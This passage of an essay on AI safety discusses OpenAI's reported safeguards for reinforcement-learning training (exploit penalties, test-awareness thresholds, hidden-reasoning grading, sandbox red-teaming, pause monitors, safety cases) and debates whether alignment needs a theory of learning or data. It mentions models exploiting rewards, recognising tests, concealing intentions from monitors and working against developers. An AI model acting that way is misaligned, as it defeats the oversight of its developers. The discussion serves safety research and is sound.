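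The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical safeguards in OpenAI's guidelines. Developers would review training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and penalise attempts to exploit them. They would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automatic graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. Developers would use checkpoints from the run to attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments). They would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and install monitors that can pause a run automatically.

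The other two parts concern the organisation. Before a run, staff would set out how it could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve it. Developers would also document the remaining risks, be able to pause or roll back training, and investigate the causes of any misaligned behaviour.

None of the safeguards in these two accounts relies on a quantitative theory of training. Two of them do rely on assumptions about its effects: that rewarding exploits makes exploits more common, and that grading the written reasoning makes it less honest. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither includes a formula for the size of the effect.

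The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. In thezvi's view, a developer who followed all of them would still not have a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. To make a safety case, a developer has to list its safeguards and also explain why they make the remaining risk acceptably small.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it depends heavily on isolation and trains frontier models without live internet access. This approach requires much less from a theory of training, because developers can argue that a misaligned model could do little damage. But they must then show that the isolation and monitoring would work against that particular model, and the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to conclude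 that sandboxing alone is not enough.

OpenAI has also invited outside assessors to examine its models. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims. The first is that training did not reward the model for working against its developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the evidence for the first stage of the assessment, which includes training data, checkpoints, records of interventions and behaviour that monitors flagged. Even if the assessors confirm this claim, the model may still tend to work against its developers, because training can produce behaviour that the training examples never contained, as emergent misalignment showed. The other three claims therefore concern what the model does under testing, what it has done in internal use, and whether monitors would detect its reasoning.

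### Whether alignment needs a theory

Two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues therefore argue in *You Are What You Eat* that testing alone cannot provide assurance about how widely used systems will behave. UK AISI is similarly worried that, without a theory, developers are building advanced AI by trial and error.

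OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends the empirical approach. The company prefers to take small steps, test continuously and learn from real use, as it did with the long-running model. Many technologies have become safer this way without a complete theory.

The disagreement is partly about which failures people can safely learn from. Trial and error works when early failures are small and visible, but it works badly when the first failure is catastrophic or when a model conceals its failures. Pachocki himself expects models to become better at recognising tests and current auditing methods to become less effective. This is a strong reason to want more than behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that a theory of training is needed. Better containment, or reliable methods for reading a network's internal computations, might be enough.

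### The right level of description

Critics of learning mechanics also doubt that it is the right kind of theory. It predicts coarse averages and does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so they see no prospect of using it to audit a network. The two-weight model gives this objection some support. Its exact fits all have the same training loss, sharpness and learning coefficient but make different predictions, so a law that uses only these three quantities cannot distinguish them.

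A more detailed theory can, if it also includes the starting weights and the update rule. Researchers do not yet know how much of this detail a theory of large networks can keep and still be simple enough to use.

Simon and colleagues reply that learning mechanics would help the researchers who do study individual algorithms. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and behavioural evaluation to psychology. The theory could make interpretability's core assumptions precise and explain how internal mechanisms arise during training, while interpretability would supply new phenomena for the theory to explain. There are small examples already. Kunin's account of networks that learn addition predicts which wave-like features appear and in what order, and the theory of word embeddings explains why the embeddings of the months lie on a circle.

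These examples make the reply credible, but the theory would still support a safety claim only indirectly. It would have to improve interpretability, which would then have to detect the harmful behaviour reliably in a large model. Critics add that simple toy models have already done more for interpretability than the more mathematical work. If they are right, the field should look for simpler theories, which is compatible with Simon's main argument.

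Another group thinks the missing piece is a theory of data. They argue that the theory of learning is now sophisticated but still has trouble explaining the most capable models, which suggests that the complexity lies in the data. A model can apply its pretraining to a new task only if the two share some structure, and nobody has a general way to measure that structure. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

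UK AISI shares this interest and asks for a "data distribution compiler", which would take a description of the desired model and work out what training data would produce it. It also asks for a theory of interactions, meaning behaviour that appears only when a model trains on two kinds of data together. A safety claim would need such a theory because a developer who checked each kind of data separately would miss this behaviour.

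But generalisation depends on the inductive bias of the network and its training procedure as well as on the data, and in Yang and Park's models it depended heavily on the random seed.
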